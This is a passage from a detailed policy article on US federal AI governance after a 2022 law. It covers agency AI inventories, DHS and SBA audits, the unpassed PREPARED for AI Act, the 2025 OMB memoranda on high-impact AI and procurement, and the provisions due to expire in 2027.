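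Many of the 282 generative AI uses were not yet in operation. Agencies had only identified a need for 84 and were buying or developing another 75. About 61 percent of the 282 were for internal support work, such as improving written communications or summarizing reports, while 15 percent were for government services and 9 percent for health and medicine. The inventories listed many office tools alongside the higher-stakes systems that most concerned Congress.

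The first government-wide total for 2024 was 1,757 use cases, which OMB later revised. The 1,757 figure is not comparable to GAO's count of 1,110, which covers only 11 agencies, or to the 1,200 from fiscal year 2022, which agencies compiled under older instructions.

### The Department of Homeland Security's own duties

The Department of Homeland Security met its own duty to issue AI policies mainly through Policy Statement 139-06, "Acquisition and Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The statement dates from August 2023, roughly two months after the deadline. The department announced it on 14 September, together with a separate policy on facial recognition, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The statement allows the department to acquire and use AI only in ways consistent with the Constitution.

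DHS (2023) credited both policies to a task force that Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had created that April. Mayorkas also appointed Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, as its first chief AI officer, six months before M-24-10 required every agency to have one. Hysen promised that the policies would keep the department's AI "free from discrimination".

The department had more trouble keeping track of its AI. In its December 2023 audit, GAO told the department to add missing information to its inventory. The department sent GAO its 2023 inventory in March 2024, but GAO found remaining gaps. A separate GAO audit in February 2024 examined how the department used AI for cybersecurity. The inventory listed two such uses, but one was not AI. GAO recommended that the department start verifying what its offices submitted, and the department agreed. Outsiders can easily spot missing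 details in a published inventory, but they have little chance of noticing that an entry is wrong or that an office has left out a system.

The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, reached a similar verdict on its wider management of AI. The report is dated 30 January 2025 and makes 20 recommendations, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer, reviewing its offices' inventories and setting up working groups. But Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes the inspector general as writing that "more action is needed".

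The department also had not carried out its AI strategy effectively. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that the inspector general blamed weak governance and a shortage of resources. The Act had provided no money for this work.

### The PREPARED for AI Act

Peters tried to put much of this system into law while OMB was still building it. On 11 June 2024 he and Thom Tillis introduced S. 4495, the PREPARED for AI Act, which they said built on the 2022 Act. The Homeland Security committee's report on the bill, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024), argues that agencies often buy AI without being able to judge whether it suits their purpose. One of its examples is an AI translation tool in a US immigration court. The tool had not been properly trained on languages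 other than English, and its errors led to the wrongful denial of asylum to a Pashto-speaking Afghan refugee.

Section 13 of the bill would have amended the Act's inventory provision. It would have added public disclosure requirements for agencies and required each agency head to send Congress an inventory report every year. GAO would have checked annually whether agencies were classifying their AI uses correctly, which might have caught errors like those at Homeland Security. The committee's report ends by stating that the bill would not amend any current law, although its summary of section 13 describes amendments to the Act.

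On contracts, the bill went well beyond asking OMB for an "initial means". It would have required agencies buying AI for high-risk uses to include contract terms on rights to government data, testing, documentation and reporting harm. The council that writes the federal purchasing regulations would have had to update them to match. The bill would also have made chief AI officers and governance boards a legal requirement.

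Unlike the 2022 Act, it would have banned some uses. Agencies could not have used AI to infer emotions from facial features or to create a social scoring system. They also could not have used AI to categorize people by biometric data and take action against them, with an exception for estimating age in child sexual abuse investigations.

The committee took up the bill on 31 July 2024. Peters offered a substitute text that focused the bill more narrowly on high-risk uses and added procedures to help small businesses compete. The members present accepted the substitute without objection, then approved the amended bill 8 to 3 along party lines. Rand Paul, James Lankford and Rick Scott voted against it, and four absent Republicans recorded their opposition by proxy. Tillis, the bill's Republican sponsor, did not sit on the committee, and none of the Republicans who did supported the bill.

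The committee's report includes no dissenting views, so it does not explain their opposition. Cost is one possible reason. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $86 million from 2025 to 2029 if Congress provided the money, far more than its estimate for the GOOD AI Act. But $77 million of that was for two optional programs to help agencies buy new technology and prototypes, and only $9 million was for the new policies and reports.

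Industry opposition was not the obvious obstacle, since IBM joined the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups in supporting the bill, according to the committee's *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill*. IBM had not been among the supporters in the June announcement, before the committee narrowed the text.

Peters filed the committee's report on 16 December 2024, but the full Senate had not voted on the bill when the Congress ended in January 2025.

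## Implementation since January 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and told OMB to revise both 2024 memoranda. He could not cancel OMB's duty to issue guidance, because Congress had imposed it by law. On 3 April 2025 OMB's new director, Russell Vought, signed two replacements, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. In announcing them, the White House promised to "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions".

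### The April 2025 memoranda

The Act shaped the outline of both documents. In M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), Vought used the Act's definition of "agency" to cover the independent regulators that Trump's 2020 order had left out. He kept the inventories, citing section 7225, and cited section 7224(d) for the contract guidance. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), is based on section 7224(d)(1). It also keeps Young's test for a "common commercial product", including her word processor example. The Act required OMB to update its approach to contracts by 23 December 2024, and M-25-22 in effect did so three months late.

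The Act set no safeguards for risky AI, so Vought was free to drop Young's, but he kept most of them. He merged her categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, "high-impact AI". It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, or critical infrastructure. Agencies must presume that 15 groups of uses are high-impact, including crime forecasting, patient diagnosis and the detection of fraud in government services.

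The safeguards for high-impact AI are largely the same as Young's: advance testing, an independently reviewed impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and, when appropriate, appeals. Chief AI officers can waive a safeguard on the same two grounds as before and must still recertify each waiver every year. The table shows where the two administrations' rules differ most.

| | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda |
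|---|---|---|
| Time to put safeguards in place | Eight months | One year, to 3 April 2026 |
| Disparities between demographic groups | Agencies must check for them and correct harmful ones | No separate duty |
| Opting out | Where practicable, for AI affecting rights | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Deciding that a listed use is not covered | Chief AI officer reports to OMB within 30 days | Another official may decide; chief AI officer informs OMB on request |
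| Serious incidents | Suppliers report within 72 hours or on a schedule matched to severity, as far as practicable | No equivalent |
| Existing contracts for risky AI | Comply by 1 December 2024 | Comply on renewal |

For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs would still have to test REACH VET, its suicide-risk model, and describe any data the model uses about legally protected groups. But the department would have no specific duty to check whether the model performs worse for some racial groups, and it would not have to let patients opt out.

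Vought also exempted small, short pilots from the safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable.

Vought was stricter than Young about the use of agency data. Young had only recommended barring suppliers from training commercial AI on this data without consent. Vought told agencies to include the ban in their purchasing processes and to keep contract terms consistent with those processes, which is closer to what Peters and Portman wanted from the GOOD AI Act. He was less strict about disclosing test results, since his rule stops contracts from blocking only internal disclosure, while Young's also stopped them from blocking publication.

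M-25-22 applies to solicitations and renewals from 30 September 2025. It also gave the General Services Administration 200 days to build an online repository, open only to executive agencies, for sharing contract language, negotiated prices and other purchasing knowledge.

Trump added another contract rule in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Agencies that buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, must ensure the contracts comply with "unbiased AI principles", which prioritize truthfulness and ideological neutrality. According to GAO, the order gave OMB until 20 November 2025 to issue guidance. OMB had to let suppliers disclose any ideological judgments in a model through documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions that steer its answers. Where practicable, it also had to avoid requiring suppliers to reveal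 a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Because this rule comes from the order rather than the Act, a later president could revoke it without Congress.

### The 2025 inventory

OMB circulated its inventory instructions within the government on 27 June 2025 but did not publish them. FedScoop obtained a copy, and its article *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* described a process much like the Biden administration's but with fewer questions. Agencies no longer had to report whether a high-impact system performed differently across demographic groups, whether people received notice of it or whether they could opt out. They did have to name any supplier and the problem the AI was meant to solve.

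The instructions gave agencies until 4 November to submit their lists and until 2 December to publish them. The first date fell during the government shutdown, as FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* noted, and OMB moved the deadlines to 22 December and 28 January 2026.

The revised instructions, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, address whether an agency must list the AI in an ordinary word processor, which the Act left open. OMB named 20 common uses, including word processor tools, meeting transcription, code generation and first drafts of documents. An agency only has to certify that it has such uses, unless one is high-impact. OMB explained that it could not leave these uses out entirely because of the agencies' "statutory obligations". It also told agencies to list a use when in doubt, and not to withhold one to hide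 inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

The combined list, last updated on 14 April 2026, contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. That article reports a 105 percent increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports an increase of nearly 70 percent. The two outlets used different totals for 2024. OMB first published 1,757 uses for that year, but several agencies had struggled to meet the deadline, and the total later rose to 2,133. The lower rate is the better measure because it uses the more complete list.

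Even 70 percent overstates the growth in actual use. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research and development projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose by about half. About 9 percent of the entries are retired systems, and most are projects still in development or in pilots.

Five agencies account for just over half the list: the Department of Health and Human Services (447 uses), NASA, and the departments of Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also found that a few large agencies dominate federal AI use.

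The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence community and AI in national security systems. It also omits most basic and applied research, and the public version omits uses that agencies may lawfully withhold. Young had required the Defense Department to publish totals, but Vought did not.

People can still use the inventory to answer questions that were hard to answer before. Agencies named Anthropic's Claude in 25 entries, mostly from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. Outsiders could use the inventory to see roughly which work the order would disrupt.

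### Disputes over what is high-impact

Agencies classified 445 uses, or 12 percent of the list, as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. In 2024, they had classified roughly 16 percent as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The number of risky uses still grew, from about 340 if the 16 percent applies to the later 2024 total.

Agencies placed another 110 uses in a category presumed to be high-impact but decided that they were not. Many agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, thought the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to determine.

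Friedler's test would catch more systems than Vought's "principal basis" test, but Young's definition of rights-impacting AI had already used that phrase. Vought added a note that AI can play a part in a high-impact area without meeting his definition. M-25-22 misstates the test as "the primary basis", which is narrower still, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one.

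For example, M-25-21 presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably is not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if a person actually makes the decision, but the public has little way to check that from an inventory entry.

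Several agencies revised their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for safeguards. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label.

### GAO on privacy and purchasing

In March 2026 GAO reported on whether OMB's guidance addresses the privacy challenges that AI creates. A panel of 12 experts convened by GAO had identified 13 challenges, and GAO judged that OMB guidance could reasonably address 10 of them. As of January 2026, the guidance fully addressed two of the 10, staff skills and the difficulty of expanding AI systems while protecting privacy. It partly addressed the other eight. For example, OMB tells agencies to test their models but does not explain how to keep sensitive data from leaking during the tests.

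M-25-21 also does not specify which privacy risks agencies should consider when they update their policies. This omission is significant because the Act requires OMB's contract guidance to address privacy. GAO recommended that OMB close both gaps by issuing new guidance or helping agencies share information. OMB did not comment. GAO compared documents with a list of expert concerns, so its scores do not measure how well agencies protect privacy in practice.

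In April 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, a separate study of AI purchases that Peters and Tillis had requested. GAO examined 13 purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, because their policies did not require it. They were therefore unprepared to contribute to the repository that M-25-22 had ordered.

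The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, because officials had concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. They did not record the lessons, although the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share an AI system's disaster damage assessments with federal and state partners because the agency had not obtained the necessary data rights. Peters and Portman had set out in 2021 to prevent this kind of mistake. Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed wanted contract terms that other agencies had already vetted. This evidence counts against OMB's 2024 decision not to write a standard clause.

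GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they do not represent all federal AI buying. The contracts also date from before M-25-22, and GAO checked the agencies' policies as of September 2025, three months before the deadline for updating them. The study therefore shows the problems that Vought's memorandum had to solve but not whether it solved them. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons and submit them to the repository. Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026.

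### The Small Business Administration's missing inventories

The Small Business Administration did not publish an inventory of its AI uses for any year from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loan programs. It released its first public inventory in March 2026, two months late, and listed seven uses.

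GAO reported on the Small Business Administration (SBA) that May. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* describes an unpublished 2024 list of 21 AI uses that SBA gave GAO. Officials told GAO that, as of March 2025, they had ended, paused or never deployed each use. GAO recommended that SBA set up and document procedures for reporting its AI, and SBA agreed.

The SBA's inspector general found wider problems in September 2026. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency had no final AI strategy or generative AI policy and had not convened its AI governance board. Its inventory also left out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent.

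The inspector general had the better argument because fraud detection is on Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses. The exemption for pilots covers the safeguards but not the inventory, so it does not settle the dispute. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

The agency faced no penalty for missing four years of inventories because the Act provides none. In response to the audit, the House Small Business Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8881, which would require yearly reports to Congress on the agency's AI, FedScoop reported. Another bill would order the agency to carry out GAO's recommendations and submit a plan within 45 days.

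### The four pilots

OMB had to identify the four uses of AI by September 2023, start the pilots by that December and give each its full set of technical features by 23 December 2025. GAO included the last of these deadlines in its September 2025 list of federal AI requirements. It searched five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda for current, government-wide requirements and found 94. OMB was responsible for 15, five of which came from the Act.

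GAO's list includes OMB's requirements but does not show whether OMB met them or name the four pilots. OMB declined to meet with GAO for the review and did not respond to a request for comments on the draft. Vought's two memoranda and the 2025 inventory instructions cite several parts of the Act but never section 7226, which created the pilots.

OMB may have acted on the pilots without publicizing them. The Act requires it to brief congressional committees on them every year until December 2027, and it could do so without a public announcement. But the pilots were the part of the Act meant to demonstrate what AI could do for the government, and other agencies can learn little from them if they do not hear about them.

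### The approach of December 2027

The contract and pilot provisions expire on 23 December 2027, and the inventory requirement expires either that day or two months later. Peters will not be in the Senate to defend them, because he did not seek another term in 2026 and leaves in January 2027, four years after Portman.

Parts of the system will remain in force after the expiry dates. Section 7224(a) has no end date, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to update its guidance by 3 April 2027 and then every two years until 2037. Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act would give chief AI officers and their council the statutory basis they now lack.

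The inventories are more vulnerable. Unless Congress renews the requirement in section 7225, they will depend on Executive Order 13960 and OMB memorandum M-25-21, and only the memorandum covers independent regulators. A president can revoke the order, and OMB can replace the memorandum as quickly as it replaced Young's.
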